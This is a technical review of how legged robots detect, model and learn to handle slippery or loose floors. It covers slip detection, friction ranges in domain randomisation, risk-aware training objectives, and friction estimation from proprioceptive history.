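By the time a robot detects a slip, it may have little room left to correct it. *SlipSense* (Liu, Cheah and Chuah, 2026) used force-sensing feet to detect slips on a robot dog after an average of 2.4 cm. This was 3.3 times finer than a standard method based on foot speed, which implies about 8 cm for the standard method. Chang and colleagues report that people often don't notice a slip shorter than 3 cm, instinctively try to recover from one of up to 8–10 cm, and are likely to fall if the foot slides further. These distances may not apply to robots of other sizes, but they suggest how little warning there is.

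A delayed reaction makes recovery harder because a fall accelerates. In the same simple model, the distance by which the body is out of balance doubles about every 0.2 seconds. The robot falls once it can no longer reach the spot where it needs to step. Holding a full cup also makes recovery harder, since the robot can't swing its arms freely to steady itself.

### Why a patch differs from a slippery floor

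A robot can walk on a floor that is slippery all over if its gait allows for slipping. Ma and colleagues showed this with AMBER-3M, a two-legged robot on a treadmill. Its usual gait assumed that the feet never slip. With that gait the robot almost never fell, even when many visitors challenged it, but a few drops of lubricant disabled it. A second gait, planned so that the supporting foot would slide 3 cm per step, worked on the lubricated treadmill at speeds from 0.26 to 0.42 metres per second, and also on the dry treadmill. A rail kept the robot from falling sideways, so the experiment did not test sideways balance.

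A robot crossing a dry floor reaches a damp patch still using its dry-floor gait. Any friction estimate from its last few steps is wrong for the next one, and one foot may have good grip while the other has almost none. If the sliding foot then reaches dry tile, it stops abruptly and the robot can trip. *Stable Walking for Bipedal Locomotion under Foot-Slip via Virtual Nonholonomic Constraints* (Colombo, Rodríguez Abella and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that accounts for sliding and stabilises a walking gait under slip in numerical tests, but a controller still has to cope with the change between surfaces.

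People have the same difficulty. When they expect a slippery floor, they slow down, shorten their strides and bring the heel down with less forward speed, all of which reduce the friction they need. They can't make these adjustments for a patch they don't expect. But the field evidence is weak that sudden changes in friction matter more than low friction in general. In a study of fast-food restaurants that Chang and colleagues describe, the correlations with workers' ratings of slipperiness were 0.34 and 0.37 for drops in friction over about a step's length, and 0.33 for average friction.

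When only a patch of the floor is slippery, the robot's next foot can land on dry tile. If the robot places that step well, it has full grip to recover.

Four-legged robots have more margin against slipping than bipeds because several feet usually share the load. Suppose a robot dog is trotting with two feet on the ground, each carrying half its weight, with one on the damp patch (μ of 0.1) and the other on dry tile (0.8). Together they can resist a sideways force of up to 45% of the robot's weight, provided the controller shifts the push to the foot with grip. A biped standing on one foot on the patch can resist only 10%. Human walkers spend about 80% of each gait cycle on one foot, so a biped with a similar gait usually has no second foot on the ground to share the load or to check the first foot's motion against.

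### Waddling on low-friction floors

*When to Waddle* (Gu, Oke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a different gait could make a biped less dependent on friction. The robot is 54 cm tall, weighs 2.29 kg and has five motors, which mostly repeat fixed rhythmic movements. In one gait, the torso stays upright, as in human walking. In the other, it leans over the supporting leg at each step, as in a penguin's waddle.

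They also moved weights inside the torso to put the centre of mass at either 1.05 times hip height, as in people, or 1.31 times, as in macaroni penguins. The robot walked on a slippery polyethylene sheet (μ = 0.12) and a rubber floor (μ = 0.45), with 10 to 20 trials for each combination. Cost of transport is the energy used per unit of weight and distance, so lower is better.

| Gait and centre of mass | Speed at μ = 0.12 (m/s) | Speed at μ = 0.45 (m/s) | Cost of transport at μ = 0.12 | Cost of transport at μ = 0.45 |
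|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, low | 0.145 | 0.107 | 6.41 | 8.95 |
| Upright, high | 0.227 | 0.044 | 4.55 | 23.58 |
| Waddling, low | 0.199 | 0.108 | 5.14 | 7.85 |
| Waddling, high | 0.261 | 0.043 | 3.56 | 24.58 |

On the slippery sheet, waddling was faster and used less energy at both centre-of-mass heights. With the high centre of mass, it also reduced the sideways speed of the feet from 0.088 to 0.032 metres per second. On rubber, the gait hardly affected forward speed, but the high centre of mass became a serious disadvantage.

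A robot can't easily move its centre of mass when it reaches a damp patch, so the two rows for the low centre of mass are more useful here. Waddling raised speed on the slippery sheet by 37% and did not reduce it on rubber, so it is a sensible default for a robot like this one when it can't tell which floor it is on.

Leaning over the supporting leg plausibly helps by keeping the force on the foot closer to vertical, inside the narrow friction cone, but this is a guess because Gu and colleagues did not measure the ground forces or the slip of the supporting foot. Every configuration was faster on the slippery sheet than on rubber, perhaps because the curved feet need to slide a little to follow the fixed movements. A larger robot with flat feet may behave differently. In simulation at a μ of 0.1, waddling worked with a wider range of gait settings than upright walking. In the physical tests,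 the researchers did not measure how often the robot fell, and each test used a uniform surface.

### The loose mat

A foot on a loose mat depends on two contacts in series, the sole on the mat and the mat on the floor. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be their friction coefficients, N the force pressing the foot down and W the weight of the mat. Coulomb's law applied to each contact gives

maximum sideways force = the smaller of μ₁N and μ₂(N + W)

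Suppose, for example, that a rubber sole presses on a rough mat (μ₁ = 0.8), and the mat, which weighs 10 N, lies on smooth tile (μ₂ = 0.2). With 200 N on the foot, friction can resist up to 160 N of horizontal force between the sole and the mat, but only 42 N between the mat and the tile. A step that pushes horizontally with 60 N therefore makes the mat slide while the sole stays stuck to it, so a sole with more grip would not help.

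Extra feet help less on a loose mat than on a damp patch. If all of a robot dog's feet are on the same mat when it slides, they move together and the distances between them don't change. A check that compares one leg's motion with another's wouldn't detect the slip.

The sensors that would reveal a sliding mat follow from the same reasoning:

| Measurement | Foot sliding on damp tile | Foot on a sliding mat |
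|---|---|---|
| Movement of the sole across the surface under it | Yes | No |
| Sideways force divided by downward force | Levels off at the friction of damp tile | Levels off near the friction of mat on tile |
| Accelerometer on the foot | Unexpected motion | Unexpected motion |
| Body speed from the legs compared with a camera tracking the walls | Disagree | Disagree |

Only the first row separates the two cases. A touch sensor that detects the sole slipping would not detect a sliding mat, whereas an accelerometer on the foot would detect the movement but couldn't identify its cause. Using both would distinguish the cases, since a foot that moves without slipping must be on something that is moving. A soft mat also breaks the assumption that the foot is stationary while the foot is still sinking into it. *TACOS* (2026), which plans footsteps from camera images, treats slip, a yielding contact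 and deforming ground as sources of the same kind of mismatch.

This analysis is derived from Coulomb's law, and no direct experiment supports it. The closest test is a demonstration in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues, 2025). Someone pulled a carpet out from under Bolt, a small armless biped, as it walked, and the robot slipped and recovered. The result is encouraging for a robot with point feet, but it is a single demonstration with no success rate. The pull also came from outside, much like the random pushes used in training, whereas a loose mat moves because the robot steps on it.

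Other experiments cover parts of the problem. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020), a policy trained on flat ground could not walk on rubber doormats with crevices, and a robot needed about four and a half hours of practice on the mats to learn to walk forward and backward. The experiment tested the mats' texture, not whether they slid. *Extended Capture Point and Optimization-based Control for Quadrupedal Robot Walking* (2021) presents a method that uses the motion of a rigid surface to plan a robot dog's steps on it. *Proprioceptive Invariant State Estimation for Humanoid Robots on Non-Inertial Ground* (2026) used motion sensors on the feet of Digit, a full-sized humanoid, to track its movement on moving ground. Sensors of this kind would register a sliding mat, but a robot has much less time to respond when a mat starts moving under a single step.

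### What simulators leave out

Standard simulators treat objects as rigid, and they usually fix the ground in place and compute friction using Coulomb's law with a coefficient that the engineer chooses. They don't model water films or folding fabric.

Even on hard surfaces, slipping in a simulator can depend on settings that have little to do with a real material. In *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a household-robot benchmark that uses the MuJoCo simulator, plates slowly rotated in a humanoid's grippers as it walked. In a simplified test with the shaking tripled, the plate slipped 0.745 millimetres in six seconds. Raising the gripper pads' resistance to twisting from 0.01 to 0.05 cut this to 0.002 millimetres, with no change to the plate or the walk.

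An engineer can approximate a damp patch by lowering the friction coefficient, μ, for part of the floor. This captures the loss of grip but not how water behaves between a sole and a tile. For example, grooves perpendicular to the direction of sliding give more friction on wet floors than grooves parallel to it, so a single coefficient can't describe a treaded sole on wet tile in every direction.

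Soft ground needs a different contact model. Kamohara, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GM-Loco*, compare several for sand and other loose grains. Simulating every grain is the most faithful method, but it is far too slow for training. The material point method treats the grains as a continuous material and calculates its motion on a fine grid, which is faster but still too demanding for thousands of simulated robots at once. They chose resistive force theory, which divides the foot into small patches and adds up the forces on those below the surface:

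force on foot = sum over patches of (resistance × depth × area)

The model calculates resistance from the material and each patch's angle and direction of travel, using formulas fitted to data on plates pushed into grains. It runs at hundreds of thousands of frames per second on one desktop graphics card.

The contact model used in training made a large difference. In tests using the slower material point method, a policy trained on rigid ground completed 98% of runs on simulated basalt gravel but none on sand or poppy seeds. A policy trained with resistive force theory completed every run on all three materials. On deep sand, that policy succeeded in 85% of runs, compared with 3% and 8% for policies trained with simpler approximations of the sideways forces.

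Kamohara and colleagues then tested policies on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. On dry sand, the rigid-ground policy kept up at 1 metre per second or less, did worse at 1.5 and could not walk at higher speeds. On real basalt, it lost its balance at every speed, despite scoring 98% in simulation. They attribute this to slipping grains combined with uneven ground. The policy trained with resistive force theory worked on both materials at up to 2.5 metres per second.

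Although this result is for sand rather than fabric, it suggests that a fast approximation can be enough for a training simulator if it gets the main forces right. The two-contact analysis suggests modeling a loose mat as a thin, unattached plate with separate friction coefficients for its top and bottom, which existing rigid-body simulators could run. The plate would slide under a simulated foot as a mat does, but it would never wrinkle or catch a toe.

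## Training in simulation with randomised conditions

An engineer who trains a walking policy in simulation must choose which values of the friction coefficient, μ, to include, but nobody knows in advance which floors a household robot will walk on. Domain randomisation trains one policy on many randomly drawn settings, so the engineer does not have to rely on a single guess.

The method began with images. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector only on synthetic pictures with random textures, lighting and camera positions. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), the detector located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them. In 2018 Xue Bin Peng and colleagues applied the same idea to a robot's dynamics instead of appearance.

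### One training episode

Let ξ stand for one complete set of physical settings, such as a friction coefficient, a body mass and a motor strength, and let p(ξ) be the distribution they come from. As before, J is the policy's average total reward, here written J(π, ξ) because it depends on the settings. Domain randomisation, as Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, write it, looks for the policy that does best on average:

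maximise over π: E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, trained a Unitree Go2 robot dog this way. At the start of each episode, the simulator randomly draws ξ, which consists of the masses and lengths of the robot's parts, its centre of mass and, for one of their policies, a friction coefficient μ between 0.6 and 1.0. The robot starts on a flat floor with a command to walk at a certain speed. At each step, the policy receives proprioception and the command, but not ξ, and outputs 12 target joint angles. The reward rises as the robot follows the command more closely and drops with slips, falls and heavy motor effort. The episode ends after 1,000 steps or when the robot falls.

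Training used 8,192 simulated robots in parallel for 250 million steps, or at least 250,000 episodes, and took about 11 minutes on a desktop graphics card. The friction coefficient μ also stayed the same throughout each episode here, so no robot stepped from a dry floor onto a damp one.

Curtis and colleagues do give the randomised simulation conditions, ξ, to the critic, a second network that estimates expected reward and is used only during training. Given ξ, the critic can predict less reward on a slippery floor, so training penalises the policy less for the movements just before a fall there.

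### Averages, tails and worst cases

This objective weights each floor by how often p(ξ) produces it, so a rare floor counts for little. Worst-case training goes to the other extreme and maximises the score under the least favourable settings in a permitted set Ξ:

maximise over π: the minimum of J(π, ξ) over all ξ in Ξ

Between the two lies conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst share α of scores. For a score R that varies from episode to episode,

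CVaR_α(R) = max over η of ( η − E[max(η − R, 0)] / α )

The maximum occurs when η is the score that separates the worst share α from the rest. CVaR equals the ordinary average when α is 1 and approaches the worst case as α shrinks towards zero.

In the earlier example, the brisk gait scores 1 on dry floors and 0 on damp ones, and the careful gait scores 0.95 on both. If 1% of floors are damp, the choice of objective decides which gait wins:

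| Objective | Brisk gait | Careful gait |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| CVaR, worst 25% of episodes | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| CVaR, worst 5% of episodes | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0.95 |

Maximising CVaR directly puts little weight on good episodes, so the policy learns less from successes. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) therefore maximised the ordinary average while requiring CVaR to stay above a minimum, which they raised as the policy improved.

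Worst-case training also fails if Ξ includes a floor on which no policy can stay upright, because every policy then has the same worst score and the objective can't rank them.

Changing the training objective also doesn't add new floors to the simulation. If the friction coefficient μ never drops below 0.4 in training, none of these methods can prepare a robot for a more slippery floor.

### How the range decides what the robot learns

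When the simulator draws μ evenly between a and b, and a is below 0.25, the share of floors slicker than 0.25 is

(0.25 − a) / (b − a)

A range of 0.05 to 1.5 gives 0.20/1.45, or about 14%. A range of 0.4 to 1.2 contains no such floors, however long training lasts.

Published friction ranges differ by about this much. *A Trainable CPG Framework for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) and *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) cover only floors with good grip. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes friction almost as low as zero, and *PACE* (2026), *DAMP* (2026) and *CTBC* (2025) are in between. The last column of the table is an illustration, based on the assumption that the brisk gait falls on every floor with friction below 0.25 and succeeds on all others. The careful gait would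 average 0.95 in every row.

| Source | Robot | Range of μ | Floors below 0.25 | Brisk gait's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* | Robot dog | 0.6–1.4 | 0% | 1.00 |
| *A Trainable CPG Framework for Quadruped Locomotion* | Robot dog | 0.4–1.25 | 0% | 1.00 |
| *CTBC* | Biped on wheels | 0.2–1.6 | 3.6% | 0.96 |
| *DAMP* | Humanoid | 0.1–2.0 | 7.9% | 0.92 |
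| *PACE* | Robot dog | 0.1–1.25 | 13.0% | 0.87 |
| *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Robot dog on wheels | 0.05–1.5 | 13.8% | 0.86 |

With these invented scores, training would settle on the brisk gait in the first three rows and the careful gait in the others. The third row includes slick floors, but too few to change the result. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise notes that a range containing the true value is of little use if almost none of the probability lies near it. The upper limit matters too. The ranges in *PACE* and *DAMP* both start at 0.1, but raising the top from 1.25 to 2.0 cuts the share of slick floors by two-fifths.

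These shares are accurate only if the published coefficient is the one that acts between foot and floor. Some simulators average a value for the foot with a value for the floor, which makes the true range narrower than the published one.

The way a simulator draws random values can distort p(ξ) further. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes the standard method for randomising friction in Isaac Lab, a widely used training simulator. The method draws static and sliding friction independently, then lowers the sliding value to the static one wherever it is higher. If both ranges are 0.5 to 1.2, this happens in half of all draws, so on half the simulated floors grip doesn't drop at all when a foot starts to slide. The paper fixes this by drawing the sliding value first and then a static value above it.

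### The price of a wide range

If a seventh of the training floors are slick and the policy can't tell which, short, slow steps may earn the best average score even though they waste time on the other floors. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that such a policy may be conservative even on the nominal robot, whose settings match the engineer's best estimates. Frey and colleagues likewise describe domain randomisation as producing an average solution that doesn't suit any particular robot or place.

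*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of randomisation ranges for a simulated humanoid. Friction varied by up to 20%, 40% or 60% either way, and the ranges for masses, damping and delays mostly grew with it. The typical error in forward speed was lowest with the middle ranges, at 0.201 metres per second. It was about a third higher with the wide ranges, at 0.265, and highest with the narrow ones, at 0.345. Since many settings changed together, the experiment can't show how much friction contributed to these differences.

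Zeng and Dixit measured what a real Go2 robot gives up when it is trained to be cautious. They varied the training objective and kept the randomisation ranges fixed. They trained all the policies on flat simulated ground with random sensor noise and joint stiffness. The robot then walked on flat ground, up a ramp, and over turf that hid soft football cones 11 cm high.

| Policy | Time on flat ground | Success on the ramp | Success over hidden cones |
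|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 12 s | 30% | 55% |
| CVaR, worst 25% | 15 s | 70% | 60% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 18 s | 55% | 85% |

The most cautious policy took 50% longer on flat ground and stayed upright more often over the cones. On the ramp its short steps hindered it, and in some attempts it couldn't climb at all. The success rates are approximate, since 55% and 85% don't correspond to whole numbers out of the 15 trials Zeng and Dixit report for each policy in each setting.

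Some of that caution is just the robot stopping. When Zeng and Dixit commanded the robot to cross the cones at full speed, the robot running the most cautious policy stopped advancing once a foot was caught. A household robot that stops on a damp patch may avoid spilling the tea but fail to deliver it.

They also tried choosing the level of caution on the robot instead of fixing it in advance. An algorithm ran the three policies in turn and increasingly chose whichever earned the most reward. This took about two minutes on flat ground and on the ramp. That could be fast enough for a robot that has moved to a new building, but it is too slow for a damp patch, which a robot crosses in about a second.

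Engineers can reduce the drawbacks of randomisation in other ways. *HuMBLE* (2026) keeps the robot on flat ground for the first half of training and then adds rough terrain, so that the robot learns a natural style of movement first. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends measuring the robot as accurately as is practical and randomising only what remains uncertain. Measurement can narrow the ranges for motor strength or leg mass, which are fixed properties of one machine. It narrows the range for the friction coefficient μ much less, because floors differ from one room to the next.

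### A trial on wet vinyl

Naik and colleagues tested friction randomisation on hardware. They trained two policies for the Go2, neither of which used cameras. The policies differed only in the friction coefficient μ during training, which was fixed at 1.0 for one and randomised between 0.6 and 1.0 for the other. The robot then carried out the same sequence of commands ten times with each policy on a wet vinyl sheet, which stood in for ice. The researchers alternated the policies so that gradual changes in the surface would affect both.

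When trained with fixed friction, the robot slipped and fell in three of the ten trials walking forward, but it never fell when trained with randomised friction. Walking backward, it slipped with both policies. The two policies were hard to tell apart on carpet, so randomising friction over this modest range did not noticeably worsen performance.

Three falls against none, across 20 trials in total, is weak evidence that the randomised policy is more stable. If the choice of policy had no effect on falls, all three would still occur under the same policy about 21% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.21). Records of the body's tilt also favoured the randomised policy, which adds some support.

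If the wet sheet was anywhere near as slippery as ice, its μ was far below 0.6, and neither policy had trained on a surface that slippery. Any benefit would then have come from a gait that needs less friction in general. This is plausible because a policy that trains down to 0.6 has to keep its sideways pushes smaller than one that always has at least 1.0. However, the slips while walking backward suggest that the margin was small.

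A second experiment, on slopes, gave a clearer result. Even a policy trained without any randomisation walked well on flat ground in an indoor replica of the Moon's surface. But when the robot had to walk across the side of an incline, it fell in nine of ten trials with that policy, and in some trials with the policy trained with randomised friction. With a third policy, trained on slopes of up to 20 degrees, the robot either got across or stood still partway. Naik and colleagues suggest that this policy may have learned to stop to avoid the penalty for falling.

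### Letting an algorithm choose the range

All six ranges in the table above are fixed, although algorithms that choose ranges have existed since 2019, when OpenAI used automatic domain randomisation to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. As Curtis and colleagues describe the method, each setting starts with a narrow range. In some episodes, the simulator places a setting at the edge of its range. If the policy scores above an upper threshold there, the range widens, and if it scores below a lower one, the range shrinks.

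If this method were applied to friction, the range of coefficients might start at 0.9 to 1.1 and extend downwards as the robot learned to walk at each new lower limit. It would stop extending when the robot began to fall too often, which could happen before the range included the friction coefficient of a damp tile.

*Active Domain Randomization*, by Bhairav Mehta and colleagues (2019), instead learns a distribution of settings that challenge the current policy, so training concentrates on the policy's weak points. Curtis and colleagues object that such methods usually assume every setting is solvable. When some are not, the search can fill training with impossible settings, such as floors no robot could walk on.

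*High-speed control and navigation for quadrupedal robots on complex and discrete terrain* (2025) adjusts the difficulty of the terrain to what the robot can handle. Once a robot dog does well on the current terrain, a generator retrains on the terrain the robot managed and produces new maps. If the robot scores too low on those, the algorithm lowers the difficulty in small steps until the robot can manage them. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses success rate to decide when to start widening its ranges for lighting, camera position and physics, because large variations from the start can stop training from converging.

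Curtis and colleagues' own method, GoFlow, trains the policy and the distribution together:

maximise over π and p: E[J(π, ξ)] + a × spread(p) − b × change(p_old, p)

The spread term is the entropy of p, which is highest when p covers all settings evenly. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous distribution, keeps p from changing too fast. A neural network represents p, so p can take irregular shapes, such as one that includes low friction only for light robots.

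Coverage is the share of a very wide range of settings on which a policy reaches a required score. For a simulated robot dog whose body could weigh anything up to 200 kg, a policy trained evenly on the whole range covered 1.2% of it, less than the 8.6% covered by a policy trained only at the midpoint, without randomisation. A policy trained with GoFlow covered 27.5%. For a simulated humanoid, coverage was 19.5% with uniform randomisation, 0.1% without randomisation and 27.4% with GoFlow.

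GoFlow succeeded in nine out of ten attempts to fit a gear onto a shaft with a real robot arm, with the gear's position in the gripper varying. Uniform randomisation succeeded in six, three earlier automatic methods in five each, and no randomisation in three. The difference between GoFlow and no randomisation is unlikely to be luck (p ≈ 0.02 by the same test), but the difference between GoFlow and uniform randomisation easily could be (p ≈ 0.30). Outside robotics, *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts a similar learned distribution over 25 settings to train a controller for heating buildings.

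GoFlow's first term favours settings on which the policy already scores well. This bias matters for rare hazards because the distribution of settings tends to move away from floors where the robot keeps falling. The spread term counteracts this, but the engineer still has to choose how to weight the two terms.

Some methods fit the distribution of simulated conditions to real recordings. SimOpt, which Yevgen Chebotar and colleagues introduced in 2019, adjusts the distribution until simulated movements match real ones. This can leave a robot less prepared for rare conditions, since recordings made on dry floors would shift the distribution towards dry floors.

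A second policy can also act as an adversary during an episode, learning to apply disturbances that destabilise the robot. Aljalbout and colleagues trace this method, called robust adversarial reinforcement learning, to Lerrel Pinto and colleagues. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) found that, under constant pushes, a two-legged robot trained this way lasted about 15% longer on average before falling.

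The danger is that the adversary can always do more harm by pushing harder, until the robot has no chance to learn. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, counter this by scoring the adversary on a ratio:

total cost to the robot / total squared size of the disturbances

Doubling a push quadruples its contribution to the denominator, so a harder push raises the ratio only if it does disproportionately more harm. On a simulated double pendulum, the method had the lowest cost at every level of force, including one beyond the training range. Its advantage was smaller on an easier single pendulum, and the experiments did not include a walking robot.

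### Effects the simulator lacks

Every method so far changes the numbers in the simulator's equations but not the equations themselves, so a rigid floor can't wrinkle whatever its friction coefficient. *CTBC* uses wide ranges for friction and bounce to compensate for simplified contact physics. This may produce a more tolerant gait, but the simulated ground still can't fold or sink.

Cha and colleagues state the limit mathematically. Changing ξ has the same effect on a simulated robot as leaving the settings alone and adding extra forces at its joints and body:

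motion under settings ξ = motion under standard settings + extra forces(state, ξ)

The simulator's formulas determine which patterns of extra force are possible. A policy can transfer reliably only if these include the pattern that would reproduce the real world.

One training method applies extra forces to the simulated robot directly. At the start of each episode, it gives a small neural network random weights. This untrained network takes in the robot's state and outputs additional joint torques of up to 50 newton-metres and forces on the body of up to 80 newtons. Each episode therefore has a different arbitrary error in its physics, in the hope that a policy that can handle thousands of such errors can also handle the simulator's actual mismatch with the real world. Half of the simulated robots train without these disturbances so that the policy still learns a proper gait.

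One experiment compared ordinary domain randomisation with two methods that apply random forces to a simulated humanoid during training. In one method, random networks set the forces according to the robot's state. In the other, the forces were simpler and didn't depend on its state. Each of the three methods had three training runs. The humanoid then had to walk for 60 seconds on soft, uneven ground with altered feet, none of which had featured in training. All three policies trained with domain randomisation fell within six seconds, and two of the three trained with the simpler forces fell later. All three trained with the random networks kept walking.

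The hardware results followed the same pattern. TOCABI, a humanoid 180 cm tall and weighing about 100 kg, walked comparably well with all three methods on an uneven and slippery laboratory floor. When the robot was given heavier feet and extra batteries and had to cross a gym mat 6 cm thick, every policy trained with domain randomisation fell, while every policy trained with the random networks got across. Three runs per method is a small sample.

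Training with broad disturbances can therefore prepare a robot for at least one effect that the simulator lacked, a surface that gives underfoot. However, the experiment used a thick, soft gym mat and did not include a thin mat sliding on tile.

A rough calculation suggests that the disturbances were also too small to imitate a bad slip. A 100 kg robot standing on one foot presses down with about 980 newtons. A step that needs a friction coefficient of 0.2 pushes sideways with 196 newtons, but a surface with a coefficient of 0.1 can resist only 98. The shortfall of 98 newtons exceeds the 80-newton cap on body forces. Raising the cap would cover such slips but would probably make the gait more cautious.

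These disturbances are also unrelated to how the floor looks, so they can train a robot to recover once its foot is sliding, but not to shorten its stride before it reaches the wet tile.

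## Learning the friction from the step itself

A policy trained on randomised floors uses much the same gait on all of them unless its input distinguishes one floor from another. The robot's recent motion can provide that information. When a foot slides, the leg moves further than it would on dry tile for the same motor effort, so a policy that receives the last half-second of joint readings can adjust to a slippery floor within a step or two. However, the readings differ only once the foot has begun to slide.

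### Teachers, students and half a second of history

It is hard for a robot to learn to walk and to infer what the floor is like at the same time. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) split the training into two stages because reinforcement learning alone failed to produce a rough-terrain gait in reasonable time. A "teacher" policy first trained in simulation with privileged information, which is data a real robot can't measure, such as the exact shape of the terrain. A "student" policy, which received only a history of proprioception, then learned to reproduce the teacher's movements. The student had to detect slips from this history rather than with a separate slip detector, because such detectors tend to fail in difficult conditions.

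Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, short for Rapid Motor Adaptation, applied the idea to the Unitree A1, a 12 kg robot dog. In the first stage of training, the simulator supplies 17 numbers that describe the conditions: the load and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction coefficient and the local ground height. An encoder network compresses these into eight numbers, z, which the policy uses along with its other inputs:

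z = encoder(conditions)

joint targets = policy(current state, previous output, z)

Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so z comes to represent whatever should change the gait. In the second stage, another network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate z from the last 50 states and outputs, which cover half a second. The correct z is available in simulation, so the module is trained by supervised learning to minimise the squared error of its estimate. Throughout this stage, the simulated robot walks using the module's estimates, including the bad early ones, so that the module trains on stumbles as well as smooth walking.

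Kumar and colleagues sampled the friction coefficient between 0.05 and 4.5 and resampled the conditions with a probability of 0.4% at each time step, or about once every 2.5 seconds. The robot therefore practised going from good grip to bad within one episode, which training with a fixed friction coefficient does not allow.

The module estimates z rather than friction itself. Two conditions that call for the same movements can share the same z, so the module doesn't have to tell them apart. Estimating z seems to help. In simulation, the full system succeeded in 73.5% of episodes, close to the 76.2% of a policy that received the true z. A version that estimated the physical quantities directly succeeded in 56.5%, and ordinary domain randomisation in 62.4%. *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety* (2025) nevertheless estimates friction, load and centre of mass explicitly, partly because those quantities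 keep their meaning when the robot switches policies.

In a hardware test, Kumar and colleagues wrapped the A1's feet in plastic and had it walk across an oily plastic sheet. It got across in 90% of runs. In one recorded run, two of the eight numbers changed after the robot started slipping and stayed changed as it walked on. The module's input covers only the last half second, so the later steps must still have shown some sign that the surface was slippery.

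The module updates its estimate ten times a second, so the foot in the earlier damp-patch example could slide 5 cm before the next update. The policy runs 100 times a second and can respond sooner to the change in the joint readings, but it is still using the old z.

In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) replaced the fixed window with a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. They call this state a belief. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's movements and to reconstruct the privileged information, including friction, from the belief. A decoder network does the reconstruction. The robot can walk without it, but engineers can use it to read the friction coefficient implied by the belief.

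When the robot dog ANYmal stepped onto a slippery platform, the friction estimate decoded from its controller changed after contact, and the robot took faster steps and kept its balance. With the same controller, ANYmal completed a 2.2 km mountain trail with wet and slippery stretches in 78 minutes without falling. The platform test was a single demonstration, and the hike shows that the whole system is robust but not how much inferring friction contributed.

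A full-sized biped can also catch itself after a slip. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) describes tests in which the humanoid Digit stepped onto a board coated with poppy seeds or olive oil. With a learned policy, it shifted its weight and took a corrective step once its foot slid. With two other controllers, it continued a gait planned for no slip and fell.

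These ideas have become standard. *Physical AI* describes a controller that runs a history encoder on the robot and gives the true friction coefficient only to the critic during training. *LocoFormer* (2025) uses a much longer history, which lets one policy adapt to many legged and wheeled robots. A long history helps a policy learn about the robot's own body, which stays the same from one step to the next, but it helps less with a floor that changes at the next tile.

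### What a foot that holds can reveal

Any floor with enough grip produces the same forces on a foot that holds. If the ratio of sideways force to normal force is r, the robot learns only that

μ ≥ r

A thousand such steps on the same floor raise this lower bound to the largest r among them and reveal nothing further.

Cars have the same problem. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) takes the largest force ratio reached without slipping as its estimate of friction. This works for a racing car, which spends much of its time near the limit of grip. A robot that walks gently, with r around 0.2, can only rule out very slippery floors such as ice. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) likewise describes friction as weakly observable until the tyre reaches its peak force. The way a tyre's slip grows with force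 gives some earlier indication, but that signal is noisy and doesn't always match the friction coefficient across different surfaces.

A network trained to estimate friction still has to output a number. Suppose its training floors had friction coefficients (μ) spread evenly from 0.05 to 1.5, and the robot's feet have held at a tangential-to-normal force ratio of 0.2. Every value from 0.2 to 1.5 remains equally likely, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the midpoint, 0.85. The network would output 0.85 both on damp tile with a μ of 0.25 and on dry tile with a μ of 0.8. Until a foot slips, the network's output depends almost entirely on the training range the engineer chose.

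The student policy inherits the same difficulty. *RAIL* (2026) describes an "irreducible imitation gap", which arises when a teacher can distinguish situations that look identical to the student. Imagine a teacher that takes 40 cm strides on dry floors and 20 cm strides on damp ones, with damp floors making up 10% of training. A student that minimises squared error and can't tell the floors apart will take strides of

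0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 38 cm

That is nearly twice the teacher's stride on the damp floor. *RAIL* proposes restricting the teacher to information the student can also obtain, so that the student can follow its example.

### Estimates that stay too high during a slip

An estimate can also remain wrong after the foot starts to slide. Kim and colleagues, at the Korean institute KAIST, studied this failure in system identification, the estimation of physical quantities such as mass or friction from recorded motion. Their method takes the robot's states and motor torques over the last half-second, uses a physics model to predict each next state, and looks for the friction coefficient with the smallest total prediction error. In simplified form, each adjustment is

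change in estimate = −(step size) × (effect of μ on the prediction) × (prediction error)

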